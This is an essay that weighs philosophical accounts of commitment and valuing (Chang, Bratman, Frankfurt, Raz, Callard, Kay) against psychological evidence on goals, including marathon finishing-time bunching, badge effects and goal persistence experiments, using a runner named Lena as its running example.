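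All of this concerns reasons, and Chang connects it to values only tentatively, in a footnote about Samuel Scheffler. Scheffler takes valuing a relationship to be a combination of beliefs, emotions and dispositions. Chang finds this too passive, since people often feel drawn to things they don't value, and suggests that one important kind of valuing may centrally involve willing something to be a reason. If so, commitments partly make up a person's values.

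### Whether the will adds anything

Most philosophers explain the effect of a commitment differently. Someone who punches a man in the nose acquires a reason to make amends, and someone who promises to wash a car acquires a reason to wash it. Both have met the condition of a principle that was already true, about what people who punch or promise have reason to do, so neither creates a reason out of nothing. Committing to Harry might likewise trigger a reason that was already there.

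Chang replies that no such principle could be plausible. Under it, a person who wills Harry's needs to be reasons would thereby have reason to meet them, although her willing is not what makes them reasons. But a person who wills something to be a reason takes herself to be making it one. She could then get the reason only by attempting something impossible, and anyone who saw this would be unable to commit to anybody. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang also finds explanations that appeal to the norms of a practice, human interests or values inadequate.

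The reply is good if committing is willing something to be a reason, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks committing is something else. A defender of the trigger view could say that to commit to Harry is to take on a role, as a new guardian does, and that a principle about roles supplies the reasons. Chang's process of elimination doesn't rule this out, because it covers mental states such as beliefs, desires and policies, and a role is not a mental state. The role account would still have trouble with commitments that nobody else knows about, because it isn't clear that a person can occupy the role of partner to a film star who has never heard of her. However, it also isn't clear that she has any special reasons concerning him.

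In *The Normative Insignificance of the Will*, Jason Kay (2025) rejects what he calls the standard view, which Chang shares with many opponents. On this view, a committed gardener's commitment directly gives her a further reason to garden. Kay also rejects the accompanying picture of the mind, in which the will can change what people have reason to do. Chang holds that any account of commitment must be able to explain special reasons, but if Kay is right, there may be no special reasons of that sort to explain.

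Suppose two Lenas are identical until a moment in January, when one commits to the marathon and the other to the cello. A minute later, neither has trained, spent any money or told anyone. On Chang's account, the two may now have most reason to do different things, while on Kay's, the commitments have not directly given either of them a further reason. Kay can still agree that each would be muddled if she kept her goal but refused to take the steps it required.

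Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, points out that some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving, and that these differences seem to express who they are. Facts about their psychology and surroundings don't seem enough to explain the differences. If reasons can come from the will, the explanation is that each person made it true that they had most reason to lead that life.

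Someone who agrees with Kay could deny that there is anything to explain. Perhaps the teacher had enough reason to teach and enough reason to become a banker, and she teaches because she chose to. That seems a good description of many careers. It does need an account of why it makes sense to choose what one favours if favouring it doesn't supply a reason. Kay takes up that problem in *When Reasons Run Out*, using the example of choosing vanilla ice cream over chocolate.

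One could also ask why Lena should create a reason when she could toss a coin. Chang answers that Lena may have given reasons to create one, such as that it is good for people to control what they have most reason to do and not leave it to chance. But Chang thinks there is no answer to why Lena should will running, and not the cello, to be a reason, just as there is none to why "glig" should mean one thing and not another. This stops a regress, but it also makes the choice look nearly as arbitrary as the coin toss, and to that extent Kay's position seems stronger.

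### Valuing as a policy

Bratman's account of valuing does not require Lena to create any reasons. His 2000 essay *Valuing and the Will* connects valuing with policies about what to give weight to in deliberation. These are policies about how to reason, unlike ordinary policies about how to act, such as never having a second drink before driving. Lena has such a policy if, when she plans her week, she counts the fact that an evening would suit a long run as a point in favour of keeping it free, and intends to keep doing so.

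On Bratman's account, valuing something differs both from wanting it and from judging it good. A man may badly want revenge on a colleague but have a policy of giving that desire no weight when he decides what to do. Lena can think that botany, chess and the cello are all worth somebody's time but give none of them weight when she plans her own. Someone who has settled on a policy of giving a thing weight in her decisions, and is content with that policy, already values the thing, so the commitment is part of the valuing and not merely a cause of it.

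Chang thinks that these policies are closer to commitments than any other mental state is, but she denies that they are commitments. She argues that a policy of treating something as a reason is a policy of treating it *as if* it were one. If it isn't a reason, the person is pretending, which a fully rational person wouldn't do. If it is a reason, the policy didn't make it one.

As Chang acknowledges, Bratman introduced the policies to explain which attitudes represent where a person stands when she deliberates. They don't have to create reasons to do that. In the model above, any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable. If Lena settles on 0.6, she is settling a question her reasons left open, so she isn't pretending about anything. If she settled on 0.9, Chang's charge would be fair, because she would be giving running more weight than it deserves. She would still value running in Bratman's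 sense, which seems right, since people do overvalue things.

The dilemma is therefore only a weak objection to Bratman's account as an account of valuing. A harder question is how broad a policy must be to count as valuing something. Lena might have a policy of giving weight to running, or only of giving weight to whatever helps her finish the race in October. The second policy lapses when the race is over, so it would be odd to call it one of her standing values. Most of her behaviour between January and October would fit either policy.

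### Caring, and what it makes important

Frankfurt gives deciding a much smaller role. In his 1982 essay *The Importance of What We Care About*, he describes caring about something as being invested in it, so that a person gains when it flourishes and loses when it suffers. Caring also guides what she does over time. Something can be important to a person even if she doesn't care about it, as a vitamin is to someone who has never heard of it. But caring about something also makes it important to her, even if it would not otherwise have been.

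In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt gives the example of parents, who usually find their children precious because they love them, rather than loving them because they have noticed how valuable they are compared with other children. By the same reasoning, Lena would have a reason to run because she cares about running, even if she hadn't first found it better than the cello.

Frankfurt denies that people can come to care about something just by deciding to. Someone can decide to care about a thing and later find that she doesn't. Chang objects to views based on caring because people can decide to commit, and because these views leave out the role of the will. The unhappy wife is also a difficulty for them, since she is committed to a husband she despises. Frankfurt could reply that she cares about keeping her word, or about the marriage, if not about him. He could also say that what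 she values depends on caring, not on commitment. That would concede Chang's point about commitments, but it would also mean that a commitment without caring isn't yet one of her values.

The example of parents is persuasive partly because it would be strange for them to choose their children on merit. But people seem to care about most goals at least partly because of the value they see in them. If Lena's sister asked what was so good about running, Lena could mention being outdoors and the people at the club, and she would probably care less about running if these benefits turned out to be illusory.

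### Goals and how well a life goes

Raz agreed that reasons often fail to single out an option. He thought that a person who has to choose normally finds several options that reasons support, none more strongly than the others. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, describes how important this view was to Raz, who named it "the basic belief".

His 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* adds that a person's well-being depends largely on success in the worthwhile goals and relationships they have willingly made their own. When people take on goals, they create new ways to succeed and to fail. Missing an October race would not have been a failure for Lena in January, but by April it would be, and finishing would be an achievement in her life in a way that it wouldn't be in her neighbour's.

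In this sense, adopting a goal changes what is good for a person, even if her tastes and judgements stay the same. How much she benefits from success depends on the goal's worth. Raz compares a successful gambler with a farmer who looks after his livestock. Both may get what they want, but the gambler's life goes less well because gambling is a less valuable pursuit. This also answers the worry that people could improve their lives by adopting easy goals. A person who resolves to put on both shoes every morning will succeed nearly every day, but that success has very little value.

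It is less clear how much a marathon counts on this view. Raz gives most weight to comprehensive goals, which affect large parts of a life, such as raising a family or following a profession. Lena's race might matter mainly as part of something larger, for instance staying active as she gets older. If so, she would lose little by giving up the race for another way of staying active, though taking up the cello would not be one.

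### Learning to see a value

Agnes Callard describes aspiration as the process of working to acquire a value one doesn't yet have. On her account, choosing a goal is not what makes it valuable to the person. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which people gain skills or habits that serve what they already value. If Lena has always loved hard exercise, training for a marathon is self-cultivation. If she can't yet see what runners get out of long runs, but suspects there is something to see and runs partly to find out, she is aspiring.

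Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes an apparent paradox in how a person can give herself new values. The new values are either continuous with her old ones or not. If they are, she is only working out what she already valued and hasn't really changed. If they aren't, it is hard to see how the change can be her own doing, since nothing she valued before could have led her to it. Callard answers that an aspirant, someone trying to acquire new values, looks up to the person she is trying to become and tries to understand what that person sees, rather than designing her future self from her present standpoint.

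Meanwhile she acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons. Nguyen (2021), describing the book, notes that these are admittedly defective versions of the reasons aspirants expect to grasp later. A student new to classical music might promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. The chocolate is part of her reason for listening, but she hopes one day not to need it. Callard thinks aspirants feel a conflict between their old and new ways of valuing things, which they can't settle by deciding and instead settle by learning to see the world differently.

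Chang thinks the new reason can begin at the moment of commitment, while Callard thinks the value was there before Lena started running and that her ability to appreciate it develops over months. A defender of Chang could answer that learning doesn't help with parity, since Lena might come to understand both running and the cello as well as anybody does and still have nothing to decide between two good lives. That seems correct, but the two accounts can fit together. Lena may have to choose which value to learn about before she has learned about either, and by the time she could compare them fairly, she has usually spent years on only one.

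Callard's view has its own difficulty distinguishing learning from habituation. Someone who has spent three years at something and now loves it will say she has learned to see its value, but she would say the same if she had only got used to it or found it painful to admit that the three years were a waste. Callard's view requires the value to be real, but even if it is, this person may not have seen it.

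### A worthless goal

John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who devotes himself to counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Suppose he has adopted this as his goal, has planned his summers around it and turns down invitations to keep at it. On Bratman's account he values the counting, since he gives it weight when he deliberates, and we can accept this without thinking that he should value it. Frankfurt discusses a man who cares about not stepping on cracks in the pavement. Caring about the cracks has made them important to the man, and his mistake, like the grass-counter's, is to have given importance to something that wasn't worth it.

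On Raz's account, success would add nothing to how well the grass-counter's life goes. He also can't be aspiring, even if he sincerely believes that he is learning to see something. Callard's chapter *Self-Creation and Responsibility* argues, using the example of someone who sets out to become a gangster, that if a pursuit has no value at its end, there is none to learn. Such a pursuit can only be a case of ambition, in which people make large changes in the world without coming to understand why.

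Chang's limits prevent the worst consequences. A mafioso can will himself a reason to shoot a rival in the kneecaps, but his given reasons still count decisively against it. Similarly, the grass-counter has most reason to spend his summer on almost anything else. But Chang accepts that the commitment gives the mafioso more reason to shoot, and finds this unobjectionable. It is hard to agree, because his commitment to maiming someone seems not to count in favour of doing it at all. Kay's denial that commitments directly add reasons is more plausible here.

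### A goal dropped the next day

Suppose Lena commits to the marathon on Monday and gives it up on Tuesday, before she has paid or told anyone. Chang's account allows that, for one day, she had an extra reason to run, which she both created and ended by an act of will. Chang expects people to object that this makes commitments too easy to leave, and replies that leaving is usually hard because of what has happened since. Harry, for example, has come to rely on the relationship, and the original reasons for being with him may still hold. If nothing has happened since, leaving should be easy, as when a teenager gets over a pop star.

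The reply explains why divorce is harder than getting over a pop star. If it is right, most of what makes commitments feel binding probably comes from those later effects and not from the will. Lena's one-day reason could not have held her to anything, because it lasted only as long as she wanted it to.

The other accounts give less reason to say that she valued running on Monday in the first place. Frankfurt thinks that caring takes time, because someone who cared for only a moment would be indistinguishable from someone acting on impulse. Bratman's policies are meant to keep a person's deliberation coherent over weeks and years, so one that lasts a day is at best a failed attempt at valuing. Raz could hardly count the abandoned race as a failure in her life, and one evening is too short for her to have learned what running is like.

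### A commitment kept for twenty years

Nearly everyone will agree that a woman who has played the cello for twenty years values it. By now she has the skill, a trained ear, friends in her quartet and a routine that would be miserable to lose. Raz can point to how much the success of her life depends on her playing, and Callard to what she can hear that she couldn't before. Any of these would explain why she has more reason to play than a stranger does, so her case can't show that her will has added to her reasons.

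Chang's unhappy wife is a better test, because the desire and the affection have gone. If she has been married for twenty years and still wills that her husband's interests be reasons for her, then on Chang's account they are. But she has also made vows, and he has relied on them for two decades. If she had instead committed privately to a man she despised and who expected nothing from her, it is doubtful that she would have any special reason to empty his bedpan. The case also separates commitment from value, since most people would say that she is committed to her husband but no longer values him, though she may still value the marriage.

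### What Lena values in April

The accounts give different verdicts on Lena when the neighbour knocks.

| Account | What has changed by April | Have her standing values changed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chang | Running has extra force as a reason, if she committed to it and did not merely pick it | Only if she committed to running itself and not just to this race |
| Bratman | She values her training, if she has a policy of giving it weight | Only if the policy would outlast October |
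| Frankfurt | Running has become important to her, if she now cares about it | Yes, if she would still care with no race ahead |
| Raz | Finishing is now part of her life going well | Not because of that |
| Trigger view | She may have reasons that principles attach to what she has done, such as letting a friend rely on her | Not because of that |
| Kay | Her commitment has not directly given her a further reason to run | Not because of that |
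| Callard | She may have begun to see what is good about running | Yes, to the extent that she has |

Lena's history better fits the lower half of the table. She had no great conviction in January, and her feelings about running could have changed over three months of early mornings. If she values running more in April, the most likely explanation is that she has come to appreciate it by doing it. Only Chang and Bratman allow that her choice could have changed what she values on the day she made it, and both would require more than filling in an entry form.

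## How a goal turns results into gains and losses

Lena entered her race without a target time. Suppose that in May she decides to finish in under four hours. From then on, 4:01 would disappoint her and 3:59 would delight her, although a two-minute difference meant very little to her in April. Target times are a useful test of whether goals change values because a runner can adopt one in a moment, so any immediate effect can't come from months of learning to love running.

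Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, found that people with a specific, difficult goal usually perform better than people who are just trying to do their best. In the meta-analyses their 2002 review covers, the advantage ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. For a goal to help in this way, the person has to be committed to it, be able to reach it and get feedback on their progress. When people haven't yet learned to do a complicated task, a performance target can hinder them, and aiming to find a good method may work better.

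In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues accept that goals drive behaviour but think managers overprescribe them. The side effects they list include neglect of whatever the goal leaves out, distorted attitudes to risk, more unethical behaviour, less learning and lower intrinsic motivation. The neglect needn't involve a change in values. If Lena stops phoning her sister in September, she may simply be filtering. A loss of intrinsic motivation is harder to explain as filtering, because someone who enjoys running for its own sake less than she used to does seem to have changed what she values, and in the opposite direction from the one her goal would suggest.

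According to Locke and Latham, goals affect performance because people who have a goal focus on it, work harder, keep going longer and look for better strategies. This doesn't explain why the extra work seems worth it to them.

### Goals as reference points

One explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. *Goals as Reference Points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999) proposes that a goal acts as such a point. In one of the paper's examples, repeated in the online behavioural economics chapter *Reference dependence*, Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally aims for 31 and Trish for 39, and both stop after 35, very tired. The same 35 sit-ups are a gain for Sally, who beat her goal, and a loss for Trish, who missed hers.

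If $x$ is the result, measured so that higher is better, and $g$ is the goal, the value of the result is

$$v(x-g) = \begin{cases} (x-g)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge g \\ -\lambda\,(g-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < g \end{cases}$$

When $\lambda$ is greater than 1, a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus pleases, which is called loss aversion. When $\alpha$ is less than 1, each extra minute matters less the farther the result already is from the goal, which is called diminishing sensitivity. Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\lambda$ at 2.25 and $\alpha$ at 0.88 from people's choices about gambles.

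Suppose Lena and her clubmate Priya both finish in 3:50. Lena was aiming for 4:00, so she is 10 minutes ahead and her result is worth $10^{0.88}$, or about 7.6, to her. Priya was aiming for 3:40, so she is 10 minutes behind and the same result is worth about −17.1 to her.

The formula also makes predictions about effort. For Lena, the value of running one minute faster depends on where she is:

| Lena's improvement | Added value |
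| --- | --- |
| 4:10 to 4:09 | 1.5 |
| 4:01 to 4:00 | 2.25 |
| 4:00 to 3:59 | 1 |
| 3:51 to 3:50 | 0.67 |

If each further minute costs her 1.2 units of pain, she will push on until she reaches 4:00 and then ease off. Priya, with the same legs and the same pain, would push on to 3:40. (Loss aversion might also help to explain why people keep a goal before they have put any effort into it, if dropping it already feels like falling short.)

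The numbers can vary. *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, by Higgins, Kanze and colleagues, reviews evidence that people are sometimes more sensitive to positive outcomes than to negative ones, and that they may use several reference points at once. Lena, for example, could hope for 4:00 and still be glad just to finish.

### Marathon finishing times

If many runners share a target, their finishing times should bunch just under it. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, looked for this in 9,524,071 finishing times, mostly from American races since 2000. They found 51.4% more finishers in the minute before three hours than in the minute after it. The difference was 21.7% at 3:30 and 29.6% at 4:00. The published version, which uses nearly 9.8 million times, reports the same bunching.

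Neither Boston Marathon qualifying times nor official pacesetters explain the bunching. Three hours has not been a Boston qualifying time since 1989. Pacesetters might bring groups of runners to the finish together, but the bunching also appears in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had no pace teams.

Part of the effect comes from planning, since some runners are already on pace for a round number after 10 kilometres. The rest comes from effort near the end. In a subset of 868,039 finishes with intermediate times, runners on course for a time between 3:55 and 4:02 ran the last 2.195 kilometres about 6 to 8% slower than the first 40. Runners on course for somewhat faster or slower times slowed by about 8 to 11%. Around a quarter of all runners sped up over the last stretch, compared with about 35% of those right on target for a round number.

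Runners can also adopt a new target during a race. The 2007 Chicago Marathon took place in temperatures close to 32°C, and runners who had also finished the year before took almost 42 minutes longer on average than they had in 2006. Most must have given up on their original targets, yet finishing times still bunched at 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00.

The bunching may come from only some of the runners. Allen and colleagues simulated a population in which a minority had a reference point and the rest valued every minute equally. In their best fit at four hours, only 6% of runners had a reference point, though $\alpha$ was 0.15, much lower than laboratory estimates. They caution that the simulation can't determine the proportion, because a few runners who care a lot about the target produce much the same bunching as many who care a little.

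### Runners' own targets

Most of these nine million runners were never asked about their goals, but Sackett, Wu, White and Markle surveyed runners at 15 large American marathons between 2007 and 2009. As Allen and colleagues report, 86.3% had a time goal, and nearly half of those goals fell on an hour or half-hour. Only about a quarter of the runners with goals beat them. Sackett and colleagues also ran an experiment, asking one group for a time goal before the race and another only for demographic details. Asking didn't make runners more likely to have a goal, but experienced runners who were asked set more ambitious goals and ran significantly faster.

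Markle and colleagues then examined how runners' satisfaction varied with how far they finished from their own goals. They found loss aversion, diminishing sensitivity, and a jump in satisfaction at the goal.

Standard prospect theory doesn't predict the jump, because its value function bends at the reference point but has no gap there. With the parameters above, finishing one second inside the target is worth only about 0.09 more than finishing one second outside it, while missing the target by a whole minute is a loss of 2.25. A jump adds a fixed amount of value for meeting the target, however narrowly, which is close to what a goal bonus means. Finishing times alone could not have revealed the jump, because a bend produces much the same bunching.

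It is still hard to say how much of the disappointment comes from the goal. Priya may have aimed for 3:40 because she is fitter than Lena, and then 3:50 was a bad day for her whatever her goal. A comparison of runners who chose their own goals can't fully separate the effect of missing a target from the effect of running below one's ability.

### Online badges

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, awards badges for making a set number of contributions. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues modelled a user as having a preferred pattern of activity, a value for each badge and a penalty for departing from the pattern. Such a user does more of whatever earns a badge as it gets close, then stops the extra activity after earning it. The site's overall data seemed to show the rise in activity before a badge.

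Average behavior around a goal can mislead, because only some people may change what they do to reach it. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne et al., 2020) examines how 6,916 users voted in the five weeks before and after they earned a badge for voting on 600 questions. About 20% greatly increased their voting before earning the badge, and most of them almost stopped afterward. More than 40% voted at a steady rate throughout.

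The steady users still produce a bump in the average, called phantom steering. For example, someone who votes 20 times on one random day in five and never on the others must cast their 600th vote on a busy day. If a researcher lines up thousands of such people by the day they earned the badge, that day will look five times busier than usual, although none of them was trying for it. In a survey of 70 active users, only 24% named badges as a motivation.

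So reaching a target is poor evidence that a person adopted it as a goal. A learner that inferred a goal bonus for every badge winner would be wrong about a large share of them.

Among the users who did respond to the badge, voting collapsed after they earned it, which suggests that the badge had not taught them to enjoy voting. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) mentions a similar finding, that students tend to drop out of e-learning systems just after answering enough questions for a badge. However, Hoernle and colleagues assumed in their model that a badge can't raise anyone's activity after they have earned it. If some users did come to like voting, the model could only represent that as a preference they had from the start.

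### Succeeding at one goal and failing at another

People usually have more than one goal. The simplest way to extend the formula is to calculate the gain or loss on each goal and add them. If Lena beats her target time by 4 units and misses a target at work by 4, the total is 3.4 − 7.6, or −4.2.

*Multiple Goals as Reference Points* tested this in four studies of how people feel about progress on academic and fitness goals. Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity held for each goal separately, but a success together with a failure felt worse than the sum of the two. This suggests Lena would feel worse than −4.2, as if the failure at work had also reduced her pleasure in the race. A model that gives each goal a separate reward would miss this, at least as a model of how she feels.

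### Setting goals for a later self

People choose targets they will probably miss, even though a slower target would give them a better chance of a gain. Economists have explained this with models in which one part of a person, the planner, sets goals to discipline another, the doer. In January Lena wants to train hard, but on a wet Tuesday training feels like more of a burden than it did when she planned it. The target is meant to get her to train anyway.

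Young (2024), in *Expectations or rational expectations?*, gives a version in which the best goal can be one that the person misses. The doer chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1, which is also her chance of success, and success is worth $v$. The planner sees the cost of effort as $C(e)$, but the doer feels it as $C(e)/\beta$, with $\beta$ below 1. (This is not the $\beta$ of the choice rule.) The planner then sets a goal $g$, a level of effort that leads the doer to expect success with probability $g$. If she was expecting success and fails, she suffers a further loss of $\lambda v$. That happens with probability $g(1-e)$, so she maximises

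$$ev - \frac{C(e)}{\beta} - \lambda v\, g(1-e),$$

and her best effort satisfies

$$C'(e) = \beta v\,(1 + \lambda g).$$

The planner would like $C'(e) = v$. A higher goal raises the doer's effort towards that level by giving her more to lose.

In an invented example, $v = 1$, $\lambda = 1.25$ and the cost function has $C'(e) = e/(1-e)$. The planner wants an effort of 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the doer chooses 0.33 without a goal. With a goal of 0.8, she chooses 0.5, so Lena misses her goal but makes the effort the planner wanted. If $\beta$ is 0.8, a goal of 0.2 is enough to raise her effort to 0.5, and she exceeds the goal. This illustrates Young's general result that goals people miss suit a large disagreement between planner and doer, and goals they beat suit a small one.

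Most earlier models assumed that people set only goals they will meet. That assumption fits badly with the marathon surveys and with an experiment by Clark and colleagues, which Young cites, where 47% of students completed fewer practice exams than their goal.

In Young's basic model, the planner ignores the doer's disappointment, which makes more sense for a manager than for someone setting her own goals. In the example with a goal of 0.8, the extra effort is worth about 0.05 to the planner, while the expected disappointment is 0.5. If Lena counted her own disappointment, she would do better with no goal, unless success brought extra pleasure that the formula leaves out. The jump that Markle and colleagues found suggests that success does bring such pleasure.

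A goal can't keep people disciplined if they are free to lower it when the race gets hard. Allen and colleagues speculate that this is why people like round numbers as goals. A runner can easily relax a target of 4:02 to 4:03, but the next round number after 4:00 is much slower.

In Young's model, the planner and the doer put the same value on success before and after the goal is set. The goal works only by adding a possible loss. This shows how a goal could change Lena's behaviour without changing her standing values, but it isn't evidence that those values stay fixed, because Young assumes they do.

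### Whether the value changes or only the satisfaction

A person's satisfaction with a result is a weak guide to how much they value it. Priya is disappointed with 3:50, but she would probably not swap it for a 4:05 that beat an easier target. She and Lena may agree on how good a time 3:50 is, and Priya may be unhappy only because she had hoped for better.

The effort in the last two kilometres is stronger evidence, because running harder is painful. Runners close to a round-number finishing time accept more pain to save a minute than other runners do. If they do this because they have adopted that time as a target, the goal has changed what they will give up for a faster time, not just how they feel afterwards. They may be working for the satisfaction they expect at the finish, but without the goal they wouldn't have had that reason to run harder.

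It is less clear that the adopted target is responsible. Finishing in under four hours impresses other people, so a runner could care about doing it without having set it as a goal. A better test would use a target that differs from runner to runner. Allen and colleagues tried each runner's previous time in the same marathon and found very little bunching there. But few runners may have been aiming for that time, so this result doesn't settle much either.

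If the goal is responsible, the effect looks temporary. In Chicago in 2007, runners seem to have swapped one target for another within a morning, and a value held only from the halfway mark to the finish would not be a lasting one. There is also suggestive evidence that people who finish in 4:01 are more likely to enter the same race the next year than people who finish in 3:59. The slower runners seem to come back because they still have a target to beat. If success made people love running, one would expect the faster runners to return more often.

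A cleaner test would randomly assign runners of similar ability different targets that no one else cares about, such as 3:57 or 4:03. If a target affects only satisfaction, the two groups should run equally hard and differ only in how pleased they are. If it creates a goal bonus, each group should make its extra effort near its own target, and the difference should disappear once the researchers release the runners from their targets. If it changes standing values, the change should persist after the release and also affect choices unrelated to the target, such as whether to spend a free Sunday running or at a concert.

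The researchers would need to follow the runners through months of training as well as one race. If people learn from the gains of beating targets as they do from other rewards, they might gradually come to enjoy running, and a study of a single race would miss that change.

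## Why people keep a goal when a better option appears

In April, Lena turns down a rival option that has improved since she chose her goal, which is different from trying harder because of a target time. Psychologists have studied small versions of this situation. People pick one of two goals, the researchers make the other more attractive, and most people stay with the one they picked. The experiments last minutes or hours, so they leave out the months of training and the friends at the running club that might explain Lena's refusal. Some details of the experiments help show whether people who stay are filtering or have a goal bonus.

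### What filtering and a goal bonus predict

With the earlier numbers, running is worth 10 to Lena, the cello is worth 11 with the neighbour's offer, and a goal bonus would add 4 to running. Suppose instead that she is filtering but still notices how her running is going.

| What happens | If she is filtering | If she has a goal bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her sister makes her sit down and compare the two | She probably takes the cello, by 11 to 10 | She keeps running, by 14 to 11 |
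| The cello offer improves by 5 | She probably still declines, because she isn't considering it | She switches, by 16 to 14 |
| A sore knee makes running worth 5 less | She notices, compares the two and switches, by 11 to 5 | She switches, by 11 to 9 |
| She has a free evening and no other offers | She is no keener to run than she was in January | She is keener to run than she was in January |

If Lena's goal adds a bonus to the value of running, then a gain of 5 for the cello has the same effect as a loss of 5 for running, because either change cuts running's lead by the same amount. If she is filtering information, the loss for running has a much bigger effect, since she takes in bad news about running but not good news about the cello. People could easily do some of both, so an experiment may show only which effect is stronger in its particular setting.

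### A push towards the other restaurant

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, asked 50 students to steer a hungry figure across a grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. The restaurants were equally far away, at about ten steps. The instructions did not mention goals or commitment, but they warned that each step had a 10% chance of going astray. In the tenth and last round, the game waited until a student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then put the figure one square in the opposite direction. The warning was meant to make this look like bad luck.

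The push left the student's first choice two steps farther away than the other restaurant, but 35 of the 50 students still carried on to it. None of them reported noticing anything odd about the push. The researchers also ran 50 simulations of a player who finds both restaurants equally rewarding and nearly always takes the best available move, and not one carried on to the first restaurant. A simulated player who made more random mistakes would sometimes go the long way, but no more than half the time, so such mistakes can't explain the students' 70%.

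Sunk costs can't explain much here either. People are often reluctant to waste effort or money they have already spent and can't recover. But until the student's choice became visible, every step had brought the student equally close to both restaurants, and the push cancelled the one step that led closer to only one of them.

The small stakes are harder to dismiss. Continuing to the first restaurant took two extra key presses, and pressing the same arrow key again led there. If reconsidering is even slightly tiresome, it may not be worth doing to save two steps. The result therefore fits filtering, but also a goal bonus worth a little more than two steps.

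Another experiment, with 20 students, put barriers on the map to create a crossroads. One path led to only one restaurant and the other kept both within reach, but the routes were equally good. Students took the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time when they reached the crossroads after four steps, and about 80% of the time after six. The simulated player showed no preference between the paths. Cheng and colleagues call the students' preference self-binding.

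The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 61 people. Those who reached the crossroads after four steps again tended to take the path that ruled out one of the restaurants, doing so 64% of the time. When the crossroads came at the very start, people took that path only 34% of the time, so they preferred to keep both restaurants available. On control maps with the same barriers, where both paths left both restaurants within reach, people showed neither preference. This suggests that they were responding to what each path ruled out and not to the look of the map.

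Simple versions of filtering and the goal bonus don't predict self-binding. Both paths are equally good ways to reach the restaurant a person has in mind, so someone who ignored the other restaurant, or who wanted the chosen one more, would have no reason to rule the other out. Cheng and colleagues suggest that binding oneself might save thought by leaving only one destination to plan for. But they also point out that it takes some thought to notice which path rules out a restaurant, and that when people had to choose immediately, they preferred the path that would need more planning.

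Their other suggestion is that people try to make their actions predictable, even when they are alone. A simulated observer could work out where people were heading sooner than it could for the simulated player. In a follow-up study, people stuck to their first restaurant more when someone was watching. That supports the suggestion, but it also raises the possibility of experimenter demand, the tendency of participants to do what they think researchers expect. Some students may have carried on because changing direction would look indecisive. But the students were asked to take the fewest steps, so one eager to please should have switched.

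In the last experiment, 20 students played a game like Pac-Man with two dots always on the screen. When the figure ate one, a new dot appeared, and the student could go for either the new dot or the leftover one. When both were equally far away, students had about a 57% chance of choosing the leftover dot. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for a new dot. Cheng and colleagues call this a temporal leap, because the students seem to have settled on their next dot before reaching the current one.

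The effect was small. In the statistical model covering all the distances, being the leftover dot mattered about as much as being 0.8 of a step closer. When the leftover dot was five steps farther away than the new one, students chose it only 17% of the time. People who keep a goal that takes two extra steps may well drop it if it takes five, so the neighbour's offer may or may not be enough to make Lena give up her goal.

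### Choosing a goal before seeing its cost

In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) tried to remove as many ordinary reasons for persisting as they could. Adults read four short stories, each with two characters in equal distress, such as a family of hungry kittens and a family of lost ones. One group chose whom to help before seeing the tasks involved. They then learned that their choice required the harder task, for example 20 clicks instead of 5, and could stay or switch. A control group saw the characters and tasks together before choosing.

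The 27 adults who chose first did the harder task in an average of 2.89 of the four stories, compared with 1.14 for the 29 in the control group. Results were almost identical for children aged 4 to 6, who had to copy easy or difficult drawings. The 21 children who chose first averaged 2.81, compared with 1.14 for the 21 in the control group. Data collection for the experiments with children was still under way.

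Nobody had done any work before learning the costs, so there was nothing to waste. That also rules out most of what psychologists study as escalation of commitment, in which people keep investing in a choice after bad results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* lists possible causes that include the need to justify the original decision, a feeling of responsibility for it and the wish to avoid regret. These could affect someone months into a failing project, but they should have little effect on someone who chose some kittens a few seconds ago.

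A simpler explanation, though, is that people had always preferred the kittens they chose. Chu and Schulz designed each pair so that about half of people would pick each character, but that split could occur even if everyone had a firm favourite.

The control group's choices show roughly how much this could matter. Suppose people like one character enough to do the harder task for it in some share of the stories, and take the easier task in the rest. In the control group, the favourite came with the harder task only half the time, so people should choose the harder task in half of that share. They chose it in about 28% of stories, which makes the share about 57%. In the group that chose first, the favourite always came with the harder task. With the same preferences, this group would do the harder task in about 57% of stories, or about 2.3 out of four, even if adopting a goal had no effect.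 The actual figure was 2.9, and with groups this small, the gap could be chance. Cheng and colleagues' restaurant game is less prone to this problem, because players had little reason to like one restaurant more than the other.

Chu and Schulz also worried that asking people whether they wanted to switch might sound like a hint about what to do. In another experiment, they asked 41 adults the same question, but in two of the four stories someone had already solved the chosen character's problem. Adults stayed with the harder task in an average of 0.85 of those two stories, compared with 1.41 of the two in which the problem remained. For 21 children, the averages were 1.0 and 1.5. The wording of the question can't explain this difference by itself. However, hearing that the lost kittens are safe also gives people a reason to switch, and it would matter just as much to someone who had preferred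 those kittens from the start.

People stayed with the harder task over 40% of the time even when their kittens no longer needed help. The value of the goal can't easily explain that. Some may have agreed to whichever option came first in the question.

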